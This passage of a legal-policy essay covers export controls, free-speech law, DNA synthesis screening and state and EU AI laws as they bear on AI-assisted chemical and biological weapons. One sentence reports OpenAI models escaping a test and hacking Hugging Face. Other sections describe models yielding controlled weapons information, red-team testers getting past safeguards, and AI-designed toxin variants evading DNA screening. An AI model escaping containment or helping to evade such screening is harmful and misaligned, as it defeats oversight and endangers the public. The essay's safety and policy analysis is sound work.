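The Law Reform Institute, a nonprofit, tested whether this happens in practice. Working with a specialist in arms export rules, it asked models from four American developers straightforward questions. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled under ITAR in at least one category of military item. Nobody built the items to check the answers, so the test does not show whether the information was correct.

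The theory is persuasive for listed agents. A human consultant who emailed the same text abroad would need a licence, and it would be odd if a company could avoid the requirement by having software write the email. The theory's practical results are harder to accept, because whether a reply is controlled may depend on the user's nationality, which a chatbot doesn't know, and may take hours of expert analysis to determine. Neither BIS nor the State Department had endorsed the theory in guidance when Just Security published the argument.

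The theory is much less useful for novel agents, because the answer has to contain technology for a controlled item and an unlisted toxin is not one. Suppose a chemist abroad asks a model for two production methods, one for a listed toxin and one for a toxin the model has just invented. The first answer may need a licence whatever the chemist wants it for, but the second normally needs one only if the developer knows, or is aware of a high probability, that the chemist is working on a weapon. This knowledge requirement is much the same obstacle as in the criminal cases against developers, although the EAR's definition of knowledge is somewhat easier to satisfy.

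### Export rules and safety tests

Export controls also apply to people who test whether a model is dangerous. Testers ask a model for help with weapons, record what it produces and report how easily they got past the safeguards. These records and reports can contain controlled technology, and because they are confidential, the exclusion for published material doesn't cover them. Many of the best specialists in the field are foreign nationals, and sharing controlled technology with them can require an export license.

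Bloomfield and colleagues found that one round of testing might need several authorisations from two agencies. An initial licence can take a month or more, but companies often want to finish testing within weeks. A company can then delay its product, use only American testers, or risk a violation. OpenAI complained to the White House in October 2025 that export controls were among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing" and asked for a general authorisation.

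Licensing foreign testers is less of a problem under the EAR than under ITAR. The EAR allows certain biological technology to go to nationals of the Australia Group's member countries without a licence, which covers most Western testers. ITAR has almost no comparable exemption for biological agents, so a British specialist in San Francisco may be excluded from the most sensitive tests. The agencies that administer the two sets of rules can both grant authorisations that last several years.

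Section 744.6 creates a further worry, because an American who persuades a model to describe weapons work might seem to have supported that work. Bloomfield and colleagues think this shouldn't count as support, since a tester isn't helping anybody make a weapon, and they are surely right. But BIS hasn't confirmed it, and the possible penalties include prison.

Under the proposal, BIS and the State Department would first issue guidance confirming that genuine tests don't need a licence under the rules on US persons. The guidance would also explain which licences fit other parts of the work and promise fast decisions. The agencies would then create narrow exemptions for approved organisations. These would cover only foreign specialists from low-risk countries and would require staff screening, records and audits. Neither agency appears to have acted on the proposal by early December 2026. The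 guidance on testers should be easier to issue than the exemptions, since it would only confirm the natural reading of the rule.

These obstacles most affect tests involving known agents. If a tester asks a model for a new toxin, the design may match nothing on the control list, and a foreign colleague could then see it without a licence. So the rules require more paperwork to test for the lower of Anthropic's two danger thresholds, which covers known weapons, than for the higher one, which covers novel weapons, even though an unlisted design could easily be more dangerous.

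Bloomfield and colleagues also see a benefit in the rules. If a company may be liable when its public model gives controlled biological information to foreign users, it has a reason to test the model first. That works only if the same rules allow the testing.

### China's draft list

On 16 October 2026, China proposed adding 40 technologies to its list of prohibited and restricted exports, including 23 in AI and five in biomedicine, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The draft would ban the export of 14 and require a licence for the other 26.

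荣 (2026) reports in the Tencent News article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* that a large model's core technology would need a licence if the model was trained with at least 10^26 operations, had at least two trillion parameters, or ranked among the ten most capable models in the world. Technology already public through open-source release or academic papers would be exempt.

The computing threshold is the same as in the abandoned American rule, and under both systems developers can avoid the control by publishing a model's weights. 荣 notes that Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max both exceed the parameter limit but their open versions are exempt, while Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, which is closed, is not.

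China's draft treats remote access more clearly than American law does. It covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but excludes access through programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A foreign customer could query a restricted Chinese model but could not receive a copy without a license. Commerce's June order, by contrast, had cut off queries as well.

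The three tests measure size and rank, not whether a model can design a poison. They are better suited to protecting valuable technology than to preventing weapons, and a small biological design tool could meet none of them. The comment period ran until 15 November. According to China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026), companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in the meantime.

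### Four cases about dangerous information

In the United States, any of these licence requirements, or a lawsuit to stop a release, could be challenged under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are orders or licensing rules that stop speech before it happens. It is easier to justify punishing somebody afterwards for teaching a known criminal to make a weapon, as section 842(p) does.

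The closest case on weapons is *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979). A magazine planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works, which he had pieced together largely from public sources and interviews. Judge Robert Warren blocked publication. He accepted that the article was not a set of instructions for building a bomb at home, but thought it could help a medium-sized country get one sooner. The government dropped the case that September after a newspaper printed similar information, and the magazine then published the article.

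*Progressive* is the best precedent for an injunction against releasing a dangerous model, but it isn't a strong one. A single trial judge decided it, and no appeals court ruled on whether he was correct. Judge Warren could also rely on the Atomic Energy Act, which expressly forbids people to disclose certain nuclear data and allows injunctions to stop them, whereas the injunction sections of the two weapons statutes don't mention information. The secret also came out despite the injunction, as a model's weights might if other copies existed.

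The cases on software began with encryption, which export rules treated as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program, and the government told him he needed a licence. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel ruled for him by two votes to one. It held that scientists use source code to express ideas. It also held that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint, because officials had too much discretion and applicants had no prompt access to a court.

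The digital rights group EFF, which challenged the encryption controls, compares limits on AI models to those controls and says the fight against them helped establish that "code is speech". The principle has survived, but not because of *Bernstein*. The appeals court withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case, but the government then relaxed its rules and the rehearing never took place.

The stronger precedent is *Junger v. Daley* (2000). Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption code on a course website. A different appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that code also performs functions, which the government may regulate under a less demanding test. The court sent the case back to the trial court without deciding whether the export rules passed that test.

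*Defense Distributed* concerned files for printing a plastic gun. The State Department told a Texas company to take them offline in 2013. Such files are closer to a toxin design than encryption code is, because they are used to make a physical weapon. In 2016 an appeals court refused to let the company repost the files while its lawsuit continued. It did not decide whether they were speech, and years of further litigation didn't settle the point. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas, in *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (2023), dismissed a later suit and left the company free to ask to amend it. In another challenge to ITAR, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit (2020) avoided the issue by finding that the plaintiff's planned activity needed no licence.

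### Are weights only functional?

The argument for giving weights less protection than source code is that programmers read source code and learn from it, but nobody reads a model's billions of numbers to find out what its developer thinks. Rozenshtein (2024) argued in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that weights work mainly as instructions for a machine. Mark and Scher (2025) likewise concluded in *Governing AI R&D* that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

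The argument is sound but limited, because Junger's code was protected even though it was functional. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court treated a program for unlocking DVDs as speech but still upheld an order against posting it, because the order targeted what the program did. A court could likewise give model weights some protection while leaving the government more room to regulate them.

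Function also matters, because a language model produces text, while a gun file is used to make a gun. An essay in Lawfare argues on this ground that language models are themselves "pure speech", so courts should apply their strictest test. Others reply that the text is nobody's speech. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* points out that a chatbot can name a favourite Beatle that its users and everyone at its developer would reject. The Florida judge who let the Character.AI suit go ahead in 2025 was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that a chatbot's output is speech.

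The Supreme Court has long recognised a right to receive information, which a chatbot's readers hold even if the chatbot itself has no rights. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) includes that right in its case for protection. This right provides the strongest argument against a broad ban, because the argument doesn't depend on treating model weights as an author. It is also the best way to reconcile Mark and Scher's view that the Constitution probably doesn't protect weights with their view that limits on open release or on access are a prior restraint. Both can be true if the limits also cut people off from a tool for producing and reading protected text.

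A biological design tool is easier to regulate than a chatbot because it produces sequences and structures, which are closer to a file for 3D-printing a gun than to an essay. But a protein sequence in a scientific journal is protected speech, and researchers study the internals of biological models to learn about biology. The argument that the tool's outputs are functional therefore supports a narrow control on what it can make, but not regulating the tool itself as equipment, like a centrifuge.

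### How a court would judge an approval requirement

Whether a license requirement for models would survive a free speech challenge would depend heavily on what triggers it. A rule that covers every model above a certain amount of computing power applies regardless of what the model writes. A court would probably review such a rule under *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), which means the rule must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and restrict no more speech than necessary. Preventing mass poisoning easily satisfies the first part of that test.

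A rule for models that can explain how to make a weapon depends on content, so a challenger would ask for strict scrutiny. If a court agreed, the government would need to show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it. Congress could use a computing threshold, which is easier to defend as neutral, but it would miss small biological tools and cover large models that are no use for weapons. A test of dangerous capability fits the problem better but is more open to challenge. The government's best reply, drawn from *Corley*, is that the rule applies because of what the model enables people to do, regardless of the opinions it expresses.

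CSET is too confident in arguing that section 744.6 raises no prior restraint problem because it regulates what people do rather than the information they release. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court considered a ban on giving training and expert advice to designated terrorist groups. The government said the ban regulated conduct, but the Court answered that the conduct consisted of communicating a message, and applied a more demanding test. It still upheld the ban, partly because the ban covered only help to particular groups. A prohibition on knowingly helping a weapons maker should survive for similar reasons, but a requirement to get permission before answering anyone's questions is much broader.

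Procedure could matter as much as the level of scrutiny. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required a film licensing board to decide quickly, go to court if it wanted to ban a film, and bear the burden of proof there. The Court has since relaxed these requirements for permits unrelated to content, such as those for large gatherings in parks, though officials still need clear standards.

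Export licensing does badly by this measure. Congress exempted decisions under the main export statute from the ordinary law on judicial review of agencies, and the panel in *Bernstein* objected to a similar lack of access to the courts. The June letter to Anthropic would have been especially vulnerable because it set no standard for models to meet and no deadline for a decision.

Lawmakers can fix these faults without first deciding whether model weights are speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks the answer is unclear and would build free speech protections into any licensing regime regardless. That is sensible because the protections add little burden. A law could define the dangerous capability, give the agency a few weeks to test for it, treat a model as approved if the agency doesn't decide in that time, and require the agency to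 get a judge's approval before blocking a release for longer.

The speech objection would also vary with the stage. Requiring a licence interferes least with communication when a company is training a closed model, since nobody outside the company has received anything yet, and most when weights are being published, particularly if scientists release them along with a paper. But the government also has its best reason to require approval before publication, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards. The appeals court in *Defense Distributed* found a similar point persuasive, reasoning that if it let the company repost the gun files and the government later won, the files would still be online.

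## Can controls on DNA, chemicals and laboratories catch an agent that no list names?

Selling DNA, chemicals or laboratory time is commerce more than speech, so rules for suppliers avoid most of the First Amendment problems that licensing AI models would raise. They also apply at the physical steps, where AI has so far helped least. But most of these rules depend on lists, and a supplier that compares orders with known dangers may miss a novel agent. It can still check who the customer is and keep a record of the sale. Outside federally funded research, no general American law yet requires DNA suppliers to take any of these steps, and chemical suppliers have no comparable system for screening orders.

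### What happens to an order for DNA

A biologist who needs a gene usually enters its sequence on the website of a large American supplier, such as Twist Bioscience or Integrated DNA Technologies, and receives the DNA by post. Some laboratories instead own a benchtop synthesiser, which makes DNA on site. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the industry's precautions back to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. In 2009 a group of suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members voluntarily screen orders under a common protocol.

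In synthesis screening, a DNA company checks both the order and the customer. Software compares the ordered sequence with a database of "sequences of concern", stretches of genetic code linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. If it finds a close match, a staff biologist decides whether the match matters, since harmless organisms share many genes with dangerous ones. The company also checks that the customer exists, works where they claim to and has a plausible use for the product. It can then ship the order, ask for more information, refuse the order or call the FBI.

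If screening software doesn't recognise a novel sequence as a sequence of concern, the person ordering it may also get less scrutiny. The health department's guidance, which ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* summarises, recommends that suppliers verify that each recipient of a sequence of concern is legitimate.

A flag also changes the supplier's legal position. A company that ships dangerous DNA in good faith lacks the knowledge that the weapons statutes require. If it ships after its reviewer has concluded that the customer wants a weapon, its position is much like that of a developer that ignores a specific warning.

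### Why matching weakens for new designs

Matching works because related organisms have related sequences. A gene from a listed virus, or a slightly changed copy of it, will usually trigger the software. But what a protein does depends on its shape and chemistry, and quite different sequences can produce proteins that do the same job. AI design tools can propose such sequences, and their similarity scores fall as they differ more from everything in the database.

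For *Strengthening Nucleic Acid Biosecurity Screening Against Generative Protein Design Tools* (*Science*, October 2025), Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues used AI tools to generate more than 70,000 altered versions of 72 toxins and other proteins of concern, and ran them through four DNA screening programs. The programs were good at catching the natural proteins but missed many of the altered ones. After software updates, they caught on average about 97 percent of the versions most likely to still work, according to computer predictions.

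The researchers made none of these proteins in the laboratory, so nobody knows how many of the altered toxins, including the 3 percent that the updated programs missed, are toxic. Every version also started from a known protein, which the software could use for comparison. A harmful protein that an AI model designed from scratch would have no such starting point, so the 97 percent figure is little guide to how well the software would detect the hardest kind of novel agent. The study does show that developers can quickly repair a specific weakness when somebody reports it to them in confidence.

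### What screening by function would need

The alternative is to predict what a sequence does. For example, a program might flag an order if it predicts that the encoded protein would poison human cells, even if the protein resembles nothing on the list. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want the U.S. government to require function-based criteria.

The program would have to make reliable predictions, but the best data for training it would be a catalogue of harmful functions, which nobody should publish. It would also have to raise few enough false alarms for staff to review. Suppose suppliers receive a million orders a year, ten of them dangerous. If the program catches nine of those ten but wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless orders, reviewers would have to examine about 10,000 orders to find the nine.

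The behaviour of whole viruses is even harder to predict, because it depends on many genes working together. Even King's team of specialists had to make its bacterial viruses to find out which ones worked, and a screening program would have to judge such a genome from its sequence alone. For now, predicted function is a good reason to send an order to a human reviewer but a poor basis for refusing it automatically.

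### The American rules since 2024

The White House issued its first binding screening rules in April 2024. Researchers with federal life sciences funding could buy synthetic DNA, and benchtop machines for making it, only from suppliers that followed the government's framework, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Suppliers mostly certified their own compliance. In May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave the White House science office 90 days to revise or replace the framework. Legis1 (2026), a legislative news service, reported that by July 2026 the Congressional Research Service still could not determine whether the office had done so.

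The replacement, known as NSTM-6, came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes its main requirements. People and institutions that receive federal life sciences money must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from approved suppliers. An approved supplier has to:

- run every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of DNA and RNA) through screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified;
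- verify its customers;
- report flagged orders;
- keep records for at least eight years.

A benchtop synthesiser must not run a job unless a verified screener has authorised it, though limited offline use is allowed under conditions that NIST has checked. The health department, working with the agriculture department, will publish the list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026). The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

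An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The policy also makes compliance relevant to federal payments under the False Claims Act, the main law against defrauding the government, which covers reckless disregard of the truth as well as actual knowledge. A university that certified its compliance without checking could therefore be liable, although the same recklessness would not be enough to convict it under BWATA or the CWCIA.

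How well the policy handles novel agents will depend on NIST, which has to maintain a list of sequences of concern and an algorithm for identifying them. An algorithm that considers predicted function as well as similarity could flag unlisted designs that similarity alone can miss. NIST may struggle to build one, because the policy makes the agency's duties subject to available funding.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting in *Science*, gives three American specialists' reactions to the new US policy on synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly. Esvelt welcomed the policy and hoped it would lead suppliers to screen all their customers, including those the policy doesn't cover. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed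 out that the policy applies only in the United States and only to new benchtop machines. It encourages but doesn't require manufacturers to buy back or replace older ones.

The largest gap is that a company, private laboratory or individual that takes no federal life sciences funding can buy from any supplier. A supplier with only private customers also has little reason to pay for screening. Under Leach's reading of section 262a(b), the health department might have been able to bind every supplier, but the White House relied on funding conditions. A later president can also revise or withdraw the policy.

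### The bills in Congress

The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), which Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in January 2026 as S. 3741, would close most of that gap. It would give the Commerce Department a year to write binding rules for anyone, including foreign companies, who sells synthetic DNA or synthesis machines to people in the United States. Sellers would have to screen orders against a government list, verify customers and submit to audits and surprise tests. A court could order an individual violator to pay up to $500,000 and any other violator up to $750,000.

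*AI can already evade DNA synthesis screening* (2026), a review of the bill, criticises its screening provisions for assuming that dangerous sequences will resemble known pathogens. This is mostly right, because a seller's duty covers only listed sequences, so somebody in government has to recognise a danger before any seller must look for it. The bill does, however, direct NIST to develop ways to decide whether a novel sequence is a concern and to build prototype models that predict function from sequence. It also provides a fast procedure for adding sequences to the list provisionally.

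The bill as introduced also contains a faulty cross-reference. It lets the Attorney General sue a seller that fails to comply within the grace period in "subsection (a)(5)(C)", which doesn't exist; the grace period is in (a)(5)(B). The government could still sue over a direct violation of the screening rules, but Congress should correct the reference because the ricin charge against Gibbs failed over a similar mistake.

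H.R. 3029, a much milder bill, directs NIST to do measurement research and lead the development of technical standards. The House Science Committee's summary, *The Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act*, promotes it as strengthening biosecurity "without regulation". The House passed the bill on 20 July 2026 and sent it to the Senate the next day, according to BillTrack50. Better standards would help suppliers that already want to screen, but careless suppliers could ignore them.

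A third bill, H.R. 10197, has sponsors from both parties and concerns the security of DNA synthesis in interstate and foreign commerce. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th) Congressional Activities* (2026) records its introduction on 31 August and its referral to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Legis1 lists three more competing bills, none of which, by its descriptions, would require suppliers to do any screening: S. 4363 on biodefence threat assessments, S. 4069 on standards for biological data, and S. 3952 on support for AI innovation.

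In mid-November NTI reported that S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 were still pending. If they don't pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027, they will lapse and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. NTI wants a merged bill early in that Congress. The merged bill would cover American suppliers' foreign customers, whom S. 3741 leaves out, and have NIST test screening software on AI-designed sequences.

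### The June letter and the value of records

The strongest political support came from an open letter organised by two policy groups, the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) dates its publication to 3 June 2026. The signatories include Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI. Horvitz, Endy and Esvelt also signed, as did Sayash Kapoor, a well-known sceptic of AI hype, and the chief executives of Twist and Ansa Biotechnologies.

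FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) asks Congress to require screening for synthetic DNA and the machines that produce it. It concedes that the evidence on AI's present contribution to biological threats is "genuinely mixed" but argues that the case for screening doesn't depend on any particular view of AI. It also encourages states to adopt their own requirements based on existing federal and industry guidelines.

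Suppliers have a commercial reason to agree to a mandate, since it would bind competitors that save money by not screening. ARI's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2025* (2026), a campaign leaflet for the Senate bill, quotes Twist's chief executive, Emily Leproust, as saying that the vast majority of synthesis companies are "good actors" but some are not.

For novel agents, record-keeping may be the letter's most valuable request. A company can record what it made, and for whom, even if nobody recognises the sequence at the time. If an unknown toxin appeared in a hospital patient, investigators could sequence it and search suppliers' records for the order. That would be too late to protect the first victim, but it might stop a second attack. Record-keeping may also deter customers who expect investigators to trace their orders. S. 3741 contains no express duty to keep such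 records, although its audits would be hard to run without them.

### Britain and the European Union

Britain published voluntary screening guidance for suppliers in October 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would impose legal duties on companies selling sensitive biotechnology products across the EU, including checking customers and reporting suspicious transactions. It will become law only if the European Parliament and the member states' governments agree on it.

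| Checkpoint | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening DNA orders and customers | Condition of federal life sciences funding, phasing in until October 2027; otherwise voluntary | Voluntary under the 2024 guidance | No EU-wide duty unless the Biotech Act passes |
| Making the most dangerous CWC-listed chemicals | Law | Law | Law, through each member state |
| Reporting suspicious chemical purchases | Law for listed drug-making chemicals | Law for listed poisons, explosives ingredients and drug-making chemicals | Law for listed explosives ingredients and drug-making chemicals |
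| Assessing a new genetically modified microbe | Mostly a condition of funding | Law for all laboratories | Law for all laboratories |

American screening rules may spread abroad without a treaty. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign suppliers could adopt screening if they needed it to sell in the American market. S. 3741 would create that incentive by requiring foreign companies, for example German or Chinese ones, to comply before selling to American customers.

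### Chemicals have no equivalent check

A DNA supplier has to read the sequence to make it, so the order describes the product. An order for ordinary laboratory chemicals usually doesn't reveal what the buyer will make, because the same solvent or reagent can go into a medicine, a pesticide or a poison, and the supplier sees only the chemicals ordered from it.

Governments therefore watch particular chemicals. Under the CWC, companies declare listed chemicals above set quantities. American drug law requires sellers of certain chemicals to report unusually large orders, odd methods of payment or delivery, and other signs of illegal use. In Britain, a member of the public needs a licence to buy the most strictly regulated poisons. The U.S. Department of Homeland Security ran a security programme for sites that held any of about 300 chemicals above set amounts, until Congress let it expire in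 July 2023. All these rules cover named chemicals, so they could catch the maker of a novel poison only if one of the ingredients was listed.

Suspicious behaviour is a better signal, because it doesn't depend on what the buyer plans to make. A private buyer who uses a false company name and wants delivery to a rented mailbox is worth a telephone call, whatever the chemical. A duty to report such purchases could cover chemicals that aren't on today's lists, though it would need clear criteria so that sellers don't report every amateur chemist.

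Companies that make molecules to order are the closest chemical counterpart to DNA suppliers, because customers tell them the structure they want. These companies could check each structure against the CWC's schedules, including the families defined by a general formula, and run software that predicts its toxicity. The drug industry already has such software, including the Collaborations Pharmaceuticals model. It would produce many false alarms, since some useful medicines, such as cancer drugs, are very toxic. Its predictions are also likely to be least reliable for structures unlike any that chemists have tested.

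### What must a laboratory ask?

No general American law specifies what a contract or cloud laboratory must ask a customer before making an unlisted agent. According to Legis1, the Congressional Research Service found that, apart from the Select Agent Program, no single federal law enforces biosafety and biosecurity. The criminal statutes apply to a laboratory that knows it is making a weapon, but they don't require a laboratory to find out whether its product is one.

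The White House's July 2026 policy on high-risk life sciences research goes a little further. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes National Institutes of Health director Jay Bhattacharya, who wrote that researchers, institutions and funders would be accountable for evaluating and reporting such research. Those principles suit a university project better than a commercial laboratory that fills private clients' orders.

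European law is stronger here, and it doesn't depend on a list. The EU's rules on contained use require a laboratory that works with genetically modified microbes to assess the risk, and to get official consent before starting the most hazardous work. Britain has similar rules. Because the duty applies to any genetically modified microbe, it should cover a virus newly redesigned by an AI model as well as one on a control list. It wouldn't cover a poison made by ordinary chemistry, and a laboratory can assess the risk accurately only if it knows what the new organism might do.

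Sherwood-Randall and colleagues recommend safety requirements for all American laboratories, including cloud laboratories, that get stricter as the risk increases. Such rules could require a laboratory to identify its customer, obtain a credible explanation of what the order is for and assess any unfamiliar product before shipping it. A person should also have to approve any AI agent's order that the laboratory's own software rates as hazardous. If the company in the painkiller example had followed such a rule, somebody would have read the warning about the poison.

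### Suppliers or models?

Supporters of physical controls can argue that these controls do more than rules on AI models, because they work whichever model the customer used. A DNA supplier can refuse a customer who designed a virus with an open-weight model, even though the developer no longer controls the weights. The supplier's check is also useful if AI gave the customer no help.

Physical controls also have limits. The Federation of American Scientists' *Securing Cell-Free Biomanufacturing as a Strategic National Capability* (2026) calls DNA synthesis and export controls the main regulatory safeguards against making harmful biological agents from scratch, but warns that enforcement is falling behind the technology. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, hope that more than 80 percent of companies will screen both orders and customers by 2030.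 Even meeting that goal could leave almost a fifth of companies that don't screen both.

A model developer may also learn more about a customer's purpose than a supplier who receives a name and a sequence, because the customer may spend weeks asking a chatbot questions about what the product is for. Anthropic's five cases show how ambiguous even those conversations can be, but when an agent is unlisted, the customer's purpose is often the only warning sign.

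*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) reports that a RAND study from August recommends nine measures, covering access to information, materials, detection and deterrence. The study's lead author, Steph Guerra, wants them to reinforce one another. That is reasonable, but Congress has limited time and must choose which measures to take up first.

Controls on viruses and bacteria should start with DNA suppliers. An AI-designed genome has to be made into physical DNA before it can hurt anyone, so customer checks and records would help even when screening software doesn't recognise the sequence. This argument is much weaker for chemical poisons, which have no equivalent checkpoint. The only outsiders who see a poison's design before the poison is made may be the AI model's developer and the company that makes molecules to order. The company is the better place to start,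 because it knows both the structure and the delivery address and can decline the job.

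## Do the newer AI laws supply the licensing that weapons law lacks?

No AI law in California, New York or the European Union requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model that could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act require large developers to assess that danger and report on it. The EU can also make a developer withdraw a model after release, and a bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would let the US Commerce Secretary suspend one in an emergency. All four focus on large general models and mostly don't cover biological design tools.

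| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | EU AI Act | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold, in computing operations | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 | More than 10^25 for the strictest duties | More than 10^26 |
| Duty about weapons danger | Assess it and follow a published plan | Much the same | Assess and mitigate it | Much the same as SB 53, plus outside evaluation of the largest developers |
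| Approval before release | None | None, but large developers must file a disclosure statement | None | None |
| Power to stop a dangerous model | None | None | Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall it | Commerce Secretary could suspend it |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order |
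| Status | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, Commission enforcement since August 2026 | Introduced in July 2026 |

### California makes companies keep their own promises

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. One way a model can do this is by giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), doesn't refer to any control list, so it covers help with a novel agent. It excludes information that is already public in much the same form, which rules out some help with known poisons but shouldn't rule out a design that a model has just invented. A poison meant for one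 victim would fall well short of the casualty threshold.

Under California's SB 53, a developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework describes how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, what precautions it takes and how it decides whether to release a model, but the company chooses the standards. If a developer promises to put a tested filter on any model it sells that can give expert weapons advice, and then sells such a model unfiltered, the state's attorney general can sue. A competitor that promised only to consider a filter could sell the same model unfiltered without breaching the law. A developer can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

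ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law doesn't require developers to mitigate the risk in any way. This is slightly too strong, since a company has to carry out whatever precautions its framework promises. But nobody outside the company decides whether those precautions are enough, and the maximum penalty for one violation is only 0.2 percent of the revenue threshold for these duties.

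Timing is another weakness. A developer must publish a report on each new frontier model before or when it releases the model. Officials might therefore first read about a dangerous open-weight model as people start downloading it.

In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed. OpenAI's own models had escaped a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two more laws. One sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations, and the other requires a registry of AI auditors by January 2029, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Neither law creates a licence, though those auditors could one day examine applications for one.

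### New York dropped its ban on unreasonable risk

New York came closer to setting a standard for release. The RAISE Act, as signed by Governor Kathy Hochul in December 2025, prohibited large developers from deploying a model if doing so would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm included the death or serious injury of at least 100 people through a chemical or biological weapon. Developers would still have judged the risk first, but the state could have argued in court that a release was unreasonable even if the developer had kept all its promises.

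Hochul had signed the Act on condition that the legislature amend it, and the March 2026 amendments removed the ban. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that they also removed the requirement for a yearly independent audit and cut the maximum penalties by 90%. Most of what remains follows SB 53, though New York generally requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

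New York has a registration requirement that resembles a licence but gives the regulator no grounds for refusing a model because it can design a toxin. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid a fee. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, not what its models can do. The regulator can write further rules, including on reporting and publication, but a rule requiring approval of models would be hard to defend after the legislature removed the release standard.

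### Europe can order a model off the market

The EU AI Act imposes its strictest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Article 55 requires the developer to test the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Unlike SB 53, the Act makes mitigation a legal duty, so a developer can't comply merely by keeping a weak promise.

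A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can comply. Every signatory to its safety chapter must assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, among other categories. Signatories also commit to release a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. This commitment restricts release, but the developer is the first to decide whether a model meets it.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. Under Article 93 it can also restrict a model's availability or have the model withdrawn or recalled, and a developer that refuses faces the fines in the table. The main obstacle under BWATA and the CWCIA is proving that someone at the company knew of a particular poisoner, and the Commission doesn't have to prove that.

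These powers are much weaker against published weights, because the Commission can't retrieve copies people have already downloaded. The Act covers open-weight models with systemic risk, so the difficulty is practical rather than legal.

### Why ESM3 may fall outside the Act

These powers apply only if a model counts as general-purpose. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) examined ESM3, a well-known family of protein design models from the company EvolutionaryScale. Given part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, ESM3 predicts the rest. Scientists can use it to design medicines and vaccines. Qureshi and colleagues judged that it might also make four of seven steps towards a biological weapon easier, though they acknowledge that this is subjective and not based on experiments.

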